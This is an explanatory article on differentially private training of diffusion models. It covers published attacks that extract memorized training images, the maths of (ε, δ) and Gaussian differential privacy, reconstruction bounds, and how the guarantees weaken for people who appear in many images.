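# Differentially private training of diffusion models as a guarantee against memorization

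## Memorized training images and the definition of differential privacy

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by gradually removing noise from a field of random values. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen are diffusion models. These models are trained on very large collections of images, and they sometimes output a near-copy of one of them, such as a photograph of an identifiable person. Researchers call this memorization. Differentially private training puts a proven limit on how much any one training image can change the resulting model. Other precautions, such as deleting duplicates or filtering outputs, can be tested but offer no such proof.

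### How training works, and why it can store images

Training repeats a short exercise many thousands of times:

1. Take an image x from the training set.
2. Pick a random time step t and draw a field of Gaussian noise η, the same size as the image.
3. Mix the two. A schedule a_t sets the proportions: at a_t = 1 the mixture is the clean image, at a_t = 0 it is pure noise.
4. Give the mixture and t to the network f, which returns a guess at η.
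5. Change the network's weights slightly, so that the guess moves closer to the true noise.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, write the error for one image (with ε in place of η) as

‖η − f(√a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · η, t)‖²

and training lowers the average of this error over all images, time steps and noise draws. To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise and applies the network again and again, each time taking away part of the noise it predicts. Text-to-image models also feed the network a numerical encoding of the prompt.

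Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means it works on compressed codes instead of pixels. A separate, pretrained network turns each image into a code, and the diffusion network learns to denoise noisy versions of that code (Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues, 2026, *From Gist to Verbatim*). A decoder turns the finished code back into a picture. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the code has 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, 48 times fewer than a 512 × 512 colour image (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026, *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*).

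Training averages the error over a finite set of images, so the best possible solution has a closed form, which *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) calls the empirical optimal denoiser. Guessing the noise is equivalent to guessing the clean image, since subtracting the noise from the noisy picture leaves the image. For a noisy picture y at noise level σ, the best guess at the clean image is a weighted average of the training images x_i, with weights proportional to exp(−‖y − x_i‖² / 2σ²). Many images have similar weights when σ is large, which makes the average blurry, but as σ shrinks, nearly all the weight falls on the closest training image. A network that reached this optimum would therefore generate only images from its training set.

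A diffusion model that fully minimized its training loss would therefore reproduce its training images, and actual models produce new pictures only because they fall short of that minimum. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) makes this argument. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) traces the effect in a two-dimensional toy model, where the exact solution pulls samples sharply toward individual training points and the network's errors smooth out that pull.

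How far a real network falls short depends a good deal on how long it trains. Favero and colleagues trained networks of about half a billion parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, with between 2,048 and 16,384 images per subset. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Copies appeared only after a certain amount of training, which grew roughly in proportion to the number of training images. By the end of the runs, copies made up 1% of the output for the largest subset and 100% for the smaller ones. The model trained on 16,384 images produced no copies if training stopped at the onset of copying.

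Stopping training early may therefore often be an easy remedy, but the evidence is a count over 32,768 generated pictures at each checkpoint. That count gives no bound for any particular image, and unusual images may behave quite differently from the average one.

### What Nasr and colleagues extracted

The January 2023 study by Carlini et al. is still the usual reference point for extraction attacks, in which someone generates many images from a model and picks out those that are near-copies of training images. Carlini et al. count an image as extractable if an efficient procedure that does not receive the image as input can produce a picture within a fixed distance of it. For Stable Diffusion, they measured distance as the root-mean-square difference between pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and set the threshold at 0.15. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about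 0.02 on this measure.

This test is narrow. Stable Diffusion can generate a recognizable picture of Barack Obama, but the published example is more than 0.3 away from every training image, so it does not count as memorized. Someone worried about their likeness might think it should.

Nasr and colleagues targeted Stable Diffusion v1.4, an 890-million-parameter model trained on 160 million images. Because a model is far more likely to reproduce images that have many near-duplicates in its training set, they used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images as prompts. They generated 500 pictures for each caption, 175 million in all. Random starting noise normally makes each picture different, but a memorized prompt produces the same picture regardless of the noise. They therefore flagged a prompt when at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical to one another, then compared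 the flagged pictures with the training set. In *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) later used the consistency of outputs from memorized prompts to build a fast detector.

Ninety-four images passed the distance test, and manual inspection of the 1,000 most suspicious candidates brought the total to 109. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject. Most had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but this overstates how much duplication matters because the researchers had searched for duplicates.

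The 109 images extracted from Stable Diffusion came from 350,000 prompts, a yield of only about 0.03%. On Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released, the same procedure found 23 memorized images among 1,000 prompts. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the Imagen prompts came from only the most duplicated images, while the Stable Diffusion prompts also covered much less duplicated ones. More important for privacy, the authors also extracted 3 of the 500 Imagen training images that least resembled their neighbours, and each of the 3 occurred only once in the training set. The same search on 10,000 unusual images in Stable Diffusion found none that were memorized. Duplication is therefore a major cause of copying but not a necessary one, and a person whose picture appears only once in a dataset can still have it copied.

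"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports a controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 with 16 diffusion models, each trained on a random half of the data. Each model generated 65,536 pictures, for a total of about a million. A fixed distance threshold failed to identify copies because any two pictures of plain blue sky are close together. A generated picture therefore counted as a match only if it was abnormally close to one training image compared with its distance to the 50 nearest others. This test found matches for 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the dataset. Because the count pools all 16 models, it doesn't show how many images can be extracted from a single model.

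### Diffusion models against GANs, and two measures of quality

In a separate comparison, Nasr and colleagues generated about a million pictures from each of several published models, all trained on the whole of CIFAR-10. Five were generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older technique in which one network generates pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. A GAN's generator never receives a training image as input and learns only from the second network's feedback, whereas a diffusion model is trained directly to reconstruct the training images.

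| Model | Type | Training images extracted | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-DDPM | diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |

The better diffusion model leaked twice as many training images as the best GAN at equal image quality. The authors also conclude that better generators memorize more. The table supports this only loosely, because DiffBigGAN has a much better quality score than E2GAN but leaked fewer images.

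The last column is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality, where lower is better. It compares real and generated images by passing both through Inception, a standard image-recognition network, summarizing each set's internal features by their mean and covariance, and measuring the distance between the two summaries. FID doesn't reliably detect copying, because a generator that reproduced its training set would score close to zero if that set were also the reference. FID did get worse once copying began in the runs of Favero and colleagues, but they used all of CIFAR-10 as the reference and trained the model on only a small part of it.

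Papers on private training often report a second measure, downstream accuracy, which is the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained only on generated ones. This is closer to what a hospital, for example, might want from synthetic data, and a model whose images look rough can still score fairly well.

### Extraction since 2023

Stable Diffusion v1.4 and CIFAR-10 models are old, and newer generators copy less readily. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) tested this in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, using an attack that needs no access to the training data. They guessed that print-on-demand shops had filled the web with thousands of pictures that share one template, such as the same person in the same pose, and differ only in the printed pattern. So they prompted models with 108 ordinary product phrases combined with descriptions like "Floral" or "blue".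 On Stable Diffusion v1.4, 43 of the phrases produced at least one template, and the 11,400 generated pictures contained 67 templates in total. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face.

The same phrases still made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney v6.1 produce copied elements. The paper reports less copying than in older models. It gives examples but no counts for these three, so the size of the decline is unknown. In at least one case, Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced a template, but its distorted output still contained a person in the template's pose.

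Image generators of a different design can leak more. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) extracted 698 training images from VAR-d30, a model that generates an image piece by piece, as a language model generates a sentence. They gave the model part of each training image, which reveals much more than a caption does, so this number is not directly comparable to the 109 images extracted from Stable Diffusion.

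Small fine-tuned models matter here because they resemble the case in which someone would want private training, where a large public model is trained further on a few sensitive pictures. In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025) assumed an attacker who downloads both the original and the fine-tuned model and by default also has the training caption. They steered generation further in the direction that fine-tuning had moved the model, then clustered the results. They reported extracting about 20% of the fine-tuning images, but that figure mostly reflects the looser of two similarity thresholds. Under the stricter threshold, the rates in their main experiments ranged from 1% to 25%. They also tested ten checkpoints that users had shared on Hugging Face. The strict rate there was 13% for DreamBooth, which retrains most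 of the network, and 2% for LoRA, which trains only small added layers.

Attacks can also work without captions. Sharma and Martiniani take any starting picture, add a controlled amount of noise, let the model remove it, and repeat this up to 10,000 times. The picture drifts until it gets stuck, and many of the images it gets stuck on are memorized web images. They demonstrated this only on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and a CIFAR-10 model, so the result doesn't show whether current generators leak. But a model that withstood the caption-based search of 2023 might not have withstood this one, which is a reason to give failed attacks less weight.

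### Differential privacy

Tests of this kind can find leaks but cannot rule them out, because a better attack might succeed where one has failed. Membership inference, which only tries to determine whether a given image was in the training set, works on far more images than extraction does. Nasr and colleagues called differential privacy the gold standard of defence, although their own attempt to train a diffusion model with it failed.

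Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a property of the training procedure, not of any one finished model. The procedure, M, takes a dataset and returns a model. It uses random initial weights, random batches and random noise, so two runs on the same data give different models. M therefore has some probability of returning a model of a certain kind.

Two datasets D and D′ are neighbouring if adding or removing one unit turns one into the other. A privacy guarantee must specify the unit, because protecting a single image is very different from protecting every image of one person. Some papers instead define neighbours by swapping one unit for another. A swap is a removal plus an addition, so a guarantee with parameter ε under the first convention can weaken to 2ε under the second. Comparing ε across papers therefore requires checking which convention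 each one uses.

The procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S can be any set of models, such as all those that return a near-copy of a certain portrait when prompted with its caption. If D contains the portrait and D′ lacks it, the inequality limits how much more likely such a model becomes because the portrait was in the data. Since D and D′ can be swapped, the inequality also limits how much less likely any outcome becomes.

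The privacy budget ε enters the definition through the factor e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Raising ε from 1 to 10 therefore weakens the guarantee by a factor of about 8,100, not ten. For example, if training without the portrait would lead to an outcome in S once in a million runs, then, ignoring δ, the chance with the portrait is at most 2.7 in a million at ε = 1 and at most 22,000 in a million, or 2.2%, at ε = 10. Both figures are upper bounds, and the true chance may be far lower.

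The number δ is an added allowance for rare events whose probabilities differ by more than the factor e^ε. A procedure that publishes each training image with probability δ and otherwise reveals nothing satisfies the definition with ε = 0, yet on a dataset of n images it exposes nδ of them on average. Researchers therefore set δ below 1/n. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 1/n is 0.00002, and a common choice is δ = 0.00001.

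### Composition and post-processing

Two consequences of the definition make it usable for training neural networks. The first is composition, which means that several private procedures run on the same data are still private in combination. In the simplest version of the theorem, the privacy budgets add up, so a procedure with (ε₁, δ₁) followed by one with (ε₂, δ₂) satisfies the definition with (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). This holds even if the second procedure depends on the outcome of the first. Training consists of many small steps that each use the data, so one can make every step private and calculate the total budget.

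Plain addition gives a discouraging total. Ten thousand steps with ε = 0.01 each would come to ε = 100. A sharper theorem, advanced composition, exploits the fact that the losses at different steps partly cancel. For k steps with the same ε and δ, it gives a total of

ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1)

in exchange for a further allowance δ′ on top of kδ. With δ′ = 0.00001, the same ten thousand steps come to about 5.8. Composition also applies across releases. A company that trains a second private model on the same pictures spends a second budget, and someone who obtains both models faces only the combined, weaker bound.

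The second consequence is post-processing. Anything computed from the output of a private procedure, without using the data again, is private at the same (ε, δ). For any operation g on the finished model, g(M(D)) lands in a set S exactly when M(D) lands in the set of models that g maps into S. The inequality holds for every set of models, including this one, so the same bound applies to g(M(D)).

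The bound therefore holds whether an attacker generates 175 million pictures from a privately trained model, reads its weights, or cycles a picture through it ten thousand times. It also holds against methods not yet invented, and it covers every picture the model generates and every classifier trained on those pictures. It does not cover further use of the training images. If a developer trains twenty versions, compares each with the sensitive images and releases the one that matches them best, the comparison uses the data again and needs its own privacy budget.

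## What the proof guarantees for a single image

*Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues, 2022) applies the definition of differential privacy to the trained weights of a diffusion model, so each outcome is one complete set of weights. Because the definition holds for every set S of outcomes, a suitable choice of S gives a statement about copying.

### The bound applied to copying

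Take one training image x and fix a test for copying: a distance below which a picture counts as a near-copy, a list of prompts, and a number of pictures to generate. Let S be the event that at least one of those pictures is a near-copy of x. Generation involves fresh random noise, but post-processing covers that. If the model has a per-image guarantee of (ε, δ), meaning that the privacy unit is a single image, then

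Pr[S with x] ≤ e^ε · Pr[S without x] + δ

The probability on the right is the chance that a model trained on the same dataset without this image produces x by luck.

The number of generated pictures matters only through this luck. Suppose that, after training without x, a single generated picture has a chance of 10⁻²⁰ of landing close enough to x. Over 100 million pictures, the chance is at most 10⁻¹². Nobody can measure probabilities this small, so the figure is only an illustration of an image that is practically impossible to guess. With ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound is

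22,026 · 10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.00000002 + 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. Nearly all of it (99.8%) comes from δ. Lowering ε to 1 leaves the ceiling practically unchanged, while lowering δ to 10⁻⁹ would cut it by a factor of more than 400. The first term overtakes δ only at ε ≈ 16, and the bound reaches 1, where it no longer limits anything, at ε ≈ 28. For an unguessable image, then, the usual habit of judging a model by its ε alone overlooks the number that sets the ceiling.

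Adding up the limits on each image's probability of being copied gives a limit on the expected number of copies. If all 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 were as hard to guess as x, a model with this privacy budget would copy at most 0.5 of them on average. In their 2023 extraction study, Carlini and colleagues extracted 301 copies from a single model trained without differential privacy.

The bound is uninformative for a picture that is easy to guess. A model might produce a plain blue sky half the time without training on a particular photograph of one, and at ε = 1 the right-hand side is then above 1. The same happens if duplicates of x remain in the dataset after x is removed.

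### Copying as a membership test

A near-copy of x in a model's output is evidence that x was in the training set. The copying test is therefore also a membership test that classifies x as a member whenever S occurs. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the chance that it classifies x as a member when x was absent from the training set, and its true positive rate (TPR) is the chance that it does so when x was present. The copying bound then becomes TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

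Differential privacy is equivalent to a limit of this kind on every possible test. Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Picture the Epsilon*, write the requirement as two inequalities, which must hold for all tests and all pairs of neighbouring datasets:

FPR + e^ε · (1 − TPR) ≥ 1 − δ

(1 − TPR) + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ

The second is the copying bound rearranged. Together they limit how small both kinds of error can be at the same time. Neither error is limited on its own, since a test that calls every image a member misses no real members.

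At large ε, these inequalities allow very accurate tests. With ε = 10, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a false positive rate of 1%, the first limits the true positive rate to 99.996%, and the second gives a limit far above 100%. An attacker could therefore identify almost every member without violating either limit.

The usual training methods are much safer than that, because their noise follows a normal distribution. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe privacy by a whole curve, which gives the best achievable true positive rate at every false positive rate. Their main example reduces the attacker's problem to a single number. If x was absent, the number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If x was present, the mean is μ instead. The best test is to pick a threshold and answer "member" above it. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard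 normal number falls below z, a threshold at −Φ⁻¹(FPR) gives the desired false positive rate, and the true positive rate is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ). A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if no test does better than this:

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

A smaller μ means stronger privacy. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline, and μ = 3 basically non-private.

One value of μ corresponds to many pairs (ε, δ), which the following formula connects:

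δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

For μ = 2 and ε = 10, the right-hand side is Φ(−4) − 22,026 · Φ(−6), or 0.0000317 − 0.0000217 = 0.00001. So (ε, δ) = (10, 10⁻⁵) corresponds to μ ≈ 2.0, and the same calculation gives μ ≈ 0.27 for (1, 10⁻⁵). *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) lists the same values. A membership test with a 1% false positive rate can identify at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.01) + μ) of members. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, this limit is Φ(−2.06), or 2%, at ε = 1 and Φ(−0.33), or 37%, at ε = 10.

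The table extends this to other budgets, all with δ = 10⁻⁵. Its last column shows how little (ε, δ) guarantees on its own.

| ε | μ | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 10% FPR | Limit at 1% FPR from (ε, δ) alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 16% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 22% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 1.5% | 8.0% | 36% | 55% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 7.8% | 26% | 65% | 99.97% |
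| 10 | 2.00 | 14% | 37% | 76% | 99.996% |

Gomez and colleagues recommend that researchers report μ, partly because ε values with different δ are not comparable. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

### How well the curve fits real training

The curve is exact for the Gaussian mechanism, which publishes a statistic plus normal noise. If one image can shift the statistic by at most Δ and the noise has standard deviation Δ/μ, the outputs with and without x follow two normal distributions whose means are at most μ standard deviations apart. Distinguishing these distributions is the attacker's problem described above.

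For DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, the Gaussian curve is an approximation. At every step, DP-SGD shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, sums the gradients of a batch of images, and applies the Gaussian mechanism to the sum. Each batch is a random sample, so x takes part in only some of the steps, and the attacker doesn't know which. The distribution with x present is therefore a mixture of many normal distributions. Dong and colleagues prove that the curve for a long sequence of private steps approaches the Gaussian one, much as sums of random numbers approach a normal distribution.

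A limit theorem gives no guarantee for a training run of finite length, and estimates based on it have sometimes overstated privacy. Gomez and colleagues avoid this by calculating the run's curve numerically and choosing the smallest μ that doesn't overstate privacy at any false positive rate. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, they obtained μ = 1.57, though a table in the same paper lists μ = 1.3 for what appears to be the same run. The curve for μ = 1.57 was within about 0.001 of the exact one. As a rule of thumb, they expect a gap below 0.01 when the noise is at least twice the maximum gradient length and training lasts at least 400 steps.

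Converting a published (ε, δ) to μ is riskier, because some procedures satisfy (ε, δ) but no finite μ. One is the procedure mentioned earlier that publishes each training image with probability δ. An attacker can identify the published images as members without any false positives, but on the Gaussian curve for any finite μ, the true positive rate is zero when the false positive rate is zero.

In the copying example, the ceiling of one in 100,000 is accurate for the procedure that publishes images. For training that follows the Gaussian curve with μ = 2, a chance of 10⁻¹² without x can rise to at most Φ(−7.03 + 2), or about 2.4 · 10⁻⁷, which is 40 times below that ceiling. Most of the ceiling set by δ in this case therefore comes from compressing the whole curve into two numbers. A developer who wants to rely on the lower figure needs a conservative μ for the actual training run, because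 a gap of 0.001 between two curves is small for membership tests but far larger than probabilities of this size.

### Why a loose budget can still prevent copying

At μ = 2, if x is equally likely to be in the training set or not, an attacker can guess which is true with up to 84% accuracy, which is poor protection against membership inference. But the probability that the model produces a near-copy of an unguessable x is at most 2.4 in ten million. Membership is a single bit of information, while picking out one image against odds of 10¹² takes about 40 bits. A privacy budget can therefore allow membership to leak and still rule out near-copies for practical purposes.

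Whether this is good enough depends on the dataset. If a hospital trains a model on scans of patients with a certain disease, just knowing that a person's scan is in the dataset reveals their diagnosis. On a social network, everyone may already know who has an account, but the contents of users' private photographs need protection. A developer training on those photographs could reasonably accept a larger ε to get better images, provided the photographs are hard to guess.

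### Reconstruction and the attacker's prior knowledge

How hard an image is to guess depends on what the attacker already knows. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) account for this knowledge in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, which bounds how well an attacker can reconstruct an unknown training image x from a released model. Their attacker knows the model's weights, the training algorithm and every training image except x. Real attackers know much less, so the bound also applies to them.

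Knowledge about x itself takes the form of a prior, which is a probability distribution over the images that x might be. One also has to choose an error measure and a threshold below which a guess counts as a success. The measure need not compare pixels, and might only ask whether the attacker got a particular detail right. Let κ be the best success rate an attacker can reach from the prior alone, without looking at the model. Balle and colleagues prove that, for a procedure with δ = 0, the success rate γ of any attack satisfies

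γ ≤ κ · e^ε

Training with normal noise never achieves δ = 0, so they also prove a version that applies to it. For the Gaussian mechanism, writing ρ for μ²/2, it is

γ ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²)

as long as ρ is below ln(1/κ). With κ = 10⁻¹² and μ = 2, this gives 3.9 · 10⁻⁷, close to the 2.4 · 10⁻⁷ from the exact curve. For an attacker with a good prior, it is much too pessimistic. If κ is one in ten, the formula allows a success rate of 99%, while the exact curve allows 76%.

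Very large budgets can be sufficient when κ is tiny. Balle and colleagues consider an attacker who knows only that x, a list of d numbers, lies in a ball of radius 1. If a guess succeeds when it is within distance 1/2 of x, its probability of success is 2⁻ᵈ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so κ is about e⁻²¹²⁹, and even ε = 2,000 would leave the attacker practically no chance. But this assumes that the attacker considers random static as likely as a photograph of a dog. κ is far larger for an attacker who knows what photographs look like, and larger still for one who also has the caption. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) points out that a reconstruction bound means little until it is compared with the baseline, which depends on the prior and the error measure.

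*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) assumes a much better-informed attacker, who has narrowed x down to n equally likely candidates, so the baseline κ is 1/n. A shortlist of two is essentially membership inference, and longer ones describe attackers who know less. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker may know everything in a photograph of a car except the four digits on its licence plate, which leaves 10,000 candidates. On the Gaussian curve, the chance of finding the right plate rises from 0.01% to at most 0.03% at ε = 1 and at most 4.3% at ε = 10. Training at ε = 10 can therefore protect a photograph from verbatim copying without giving a short secret in it much protection.

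Hayes and colleagues compute their bound directly from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the probability q that a given image enters a batch, rather than from (ε, δ). The bound is the largest probability that an event can have when x is present, given that its probability is at most κ when x is absent. This is again the trade-off curve, with κ in place of the false positive rate. No simple formula exists for DP-SGD, so they estimate the value by simulation. They draw many outcomes from the distribution without x, rank them by how much likelier x would make them, and add up the contributions from the top fraction κ.

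To see whether the bound was needlessly high, they built an attack for the same setting. It works on the noisy gradients from every training step:

1. Subtract the contributions of all the known images.
2. Calculate the gradient that each candidate on the shortlist would have contributed.
3. Pick the candidate whose gradients best match what remains.

With a shortlist of ten, the attack's success rate against CIFAR-10 classifiers came very close to the bound at ε = 1, 10 and 100, so the bound can't be improved much for an attacker who sees all the gradients. Publishing only the finished model reveals less, and the bound may be quite loose in that case. The experiments used image classifiers, but the theorem covers any model trained with DP-SGD, including diffusion models.

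Hayes and colleagues also found that two models with the same budget can differ in how well they resist reconstruction. They fixed the budget at (4, 10⁻⁵) and training at 100 steps, then varied q and adjusted the noise to match. With a shortlist of ten, the bound on successful reconstruction was about 20% at q = 0.01 and 35% at q = 0.99, and their attack reached about 15% and 32%. The Gaussian curve gives 36% for this budget, close to the bound at q = 0.99, where nearly every image enters every batch. The curve overstates the risk when training uses small batches and few steps.

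Choosing a realistic prior remains the hard part. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) gives a procedure that estimates how unpredictable the images are, using a sample from the same population, and combines that estimate with the noise level and sampling rate of each training run. A developer can also run the procedure in reverse to find the noise required for a chosen level of protection.

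All these results derive protection against copying from a guarantee that also covers membership. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) addresses copying directly with a property called near access-freeness. For every copyrighted work c, the model's output for a given prompt must be distributed almost like the output of a "safe" model trained without c. The model is then not much more likely to reproduce c than the safe model is. One way to achieve this is to split the data in two, train a model on each half, and combine them so that only outputs likely under both remain likely. If c occurs only once in the data, one of the two models was trained without it. Vyas and colleagues report little loss of quality in their experiments, and the method needs no noise during training. But the guarantee is narrower because it covers outputs, not the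 weights or membership. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying, because the guarantee covers one prompt at a time and fails if a user combines many prompts. Even a single prompt can be enough if it draws on the ideas in a work. The per-image guarantee of differential privacy does not weaken with the number of prompts.

### What the model may still learn

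Differential privacy limits how much x can affect the trained model. It does not limit what the model learns from the other images, even if that is also true of x. This is deliberate, because a model that learned nothing from its data would be useless. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of private synthetic data as preserving overall trends while hiding any individual's contribution.

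A privately trained model can therefore generate a convincing sunset or chest X-ray, and some of its pictures will resemble particular training images. If x is a typical passport photograph, many generated portraits will share its pose, lighting and background. This resemblance is not evidence that the guarantee has failed, because a model trained without x would probably have produced similar portraits.

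Some of what a model learns in this way can still harm people. For example, a model trained on medical photographs might learn that a certain rash goes with a certain disease. Someone could then use it to infer from an ordinary snapshot that a patient may have the disease, whether or not that patient was in the training data. The guarantee also does not cover pictures that users supply. A person who already has x can upload it to an image editor based on a privately trained model and ask for variations.

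The per-image guarantee also does not cover artistic style, so a model can imitate a painter even though the guarantee limits its copying of each painting. If a dataset contains 200 works by one painter, removing any one of them leaves 199 from which the model can learn the painter's palette, brushwork and favourite subjects.

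## What the proof guarantees for a person who appears in many images

A per-image guarantee compares training with one image to training without it. If a dataset holds 20 photographs of the same woman, removing one leaves 19 from which the model can learn her face. People who worry about a model usually have all their pictures in mind, so the relevant comparison is with a model trained on none of the 20. A per-image guarantee also implies a bound for that comparison, known as group privacy, but the bound weakens quickly as the number of images grows.

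### From one image to a group

Remove the woman's images one at a time. Let D₀ be the full dataset, D₁ the dataset without her first image, and so on down to D_k, which contains none of her k images. Each dataset in this chain is a neighbour of the next, so the per-image guarantee applies to every step. Write p₀, p₁, …, p_k for the probabilities of some outcome S after training on each of them. The first step gives

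p₀ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ

The second step limits p₁ in the same way, to e^ε · p₂ + δ. Putting this into the first line gives

p₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ

and after k steps the bound is

p₀ ≤ e^(kε) · p_k + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) · δ

So ε becomes kε, and δ is multiplied by the factor in brackets. The last of its k terms is the largest, so the factor is at most k · e^((k−1)ε).

For very small groups this is tolerable. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of someone with two accounts in a system that protects each account at ε = 1. That person's effective ε rises to 2, and by the formula their δ rises 3.7-fold.

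For 20 images at ε = 1, e^(kε) is about 485 million and the factor on δ is about 282 million. Even with δ = 10⁻⁶, ten times stricter than the usual choice for CIFAR-10, the second term of the bound is 282, or about 3,570 with the simpler factor k · e^((k−1)ε). Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound no longer limits anything. At this ε and δ, that happens once a person appears in 15 images. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it happens at three images, and the second term is already 0.22 at two.

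### The Gaussian rule

Part of this collapse is an artefact of describing privacy by two numbers, since the loss from that simplification multiplies at every step of the chain. The Gaussian trade-off curve from the previous section avoids it. On that curve, one step of the chain reads

Φ⁻¹(p₀) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p₁) + μ

Each further step adds another μ, so after k steps

p₀ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_k) + kμ)

For a group of k images, μ becomes kμ. This matches the Gaussian mechanism, where if one image can shift the published statistic by at most μ standard deviations of the noise, k images can shift it by at most kμ.

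The Gaussian rule can give a much tighter bound than the (ε, δ) rule. The budget (1, 10⁻⁶) corresponds to μ ≈ 0.24. Suppose S is the appearance of some detail that all 20 images share, such as an unusual tattoo, and that a model trained without those images would produce it with probability 10⁻¹². The (ε, δ) bound for the group places no limit on the probability that the trained model produces the detail, but the Gaussian rule limits it to about 1%.

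The next table applies the rule to the more common δ = 10⁻⁵, where μ is about 0.268 at ε = 1 and 2.0 at ε = 10. The membership test is now used to decide whether the training set contained all k images or none of them.

| Images of the person | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, ε = 1 | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, ε = 10 | Highest chance of an output with prior chance 10⁻¹², ε = 1 | The same, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
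| 1 | 2.0% | 37% | 7 · 10⁻¹² | 2.4 · 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 3.7% | 95% | 4 · 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12% |
| 5 | 16% | over 99.99% | 6 · 10⁻⁹ | 99.8% |
| 10 | 64% | over 99.99% | 7 · 10⁻⁶ | over 99.99% |
| 20 | 99.9% | over 99.99% | 5% | over 99.99% |

At ε = 1, the upper limit on a membership test's detection rate rises from 2.0% for one image to Φ(−2.33 + 5.36), or 99.9%, for 20 images. Protection against copying lasts longer, as it did for single images, but the upper limit on the probability of copying still rises from a few in a trillion for one image to about 5% for 20.

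*Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues, 2023) describes ε = 10 as common in research on private image generation. At that value, little of the guarantee remains after the first image. The previous section argued that such a loose budget can still rule out copying for practical purposes, but that argument assumes that the picture occurs once. If five pictures share the detail in question, the limit is Φ(−7.03 + 10), or 99.8%.

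One could try to fix this with a smaller per-image privacy budget. To give a person with 20 images the protection that ε = 1 gives to a single image, the per-image μ would have to shrink to about 0.013, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.04 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The plain Gaussian mechanism would need 20 times as much noise to achieve this.

### Why these are ceilings and not predictions

The 99.9% in the table is the highest success rate that the proof allows for an attacker trying to recognize the woman's presence. The real rate could be 99% or barely above 1%, and only experiments can narrow that down.

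The chain of inequalities covers the worst case, in which removing each image makes the same outcome S less likely by as much as the guarantee allows. In DP-SGD, which clips each image's gradient to a fixed maximum length, this would require all 20 gradients to have the full length and point in the same direction. If they were at right angles to one another, their sum would be √20 ≈ 4.5 times as long as one gradient, rather than 20 times, and the limit on the membership test would be about 13%. The gradients from photographs of one face in different places and lighting probably fall somewhere between these cases, but the proof has to hold for every dataset, so it must cover the worst case.

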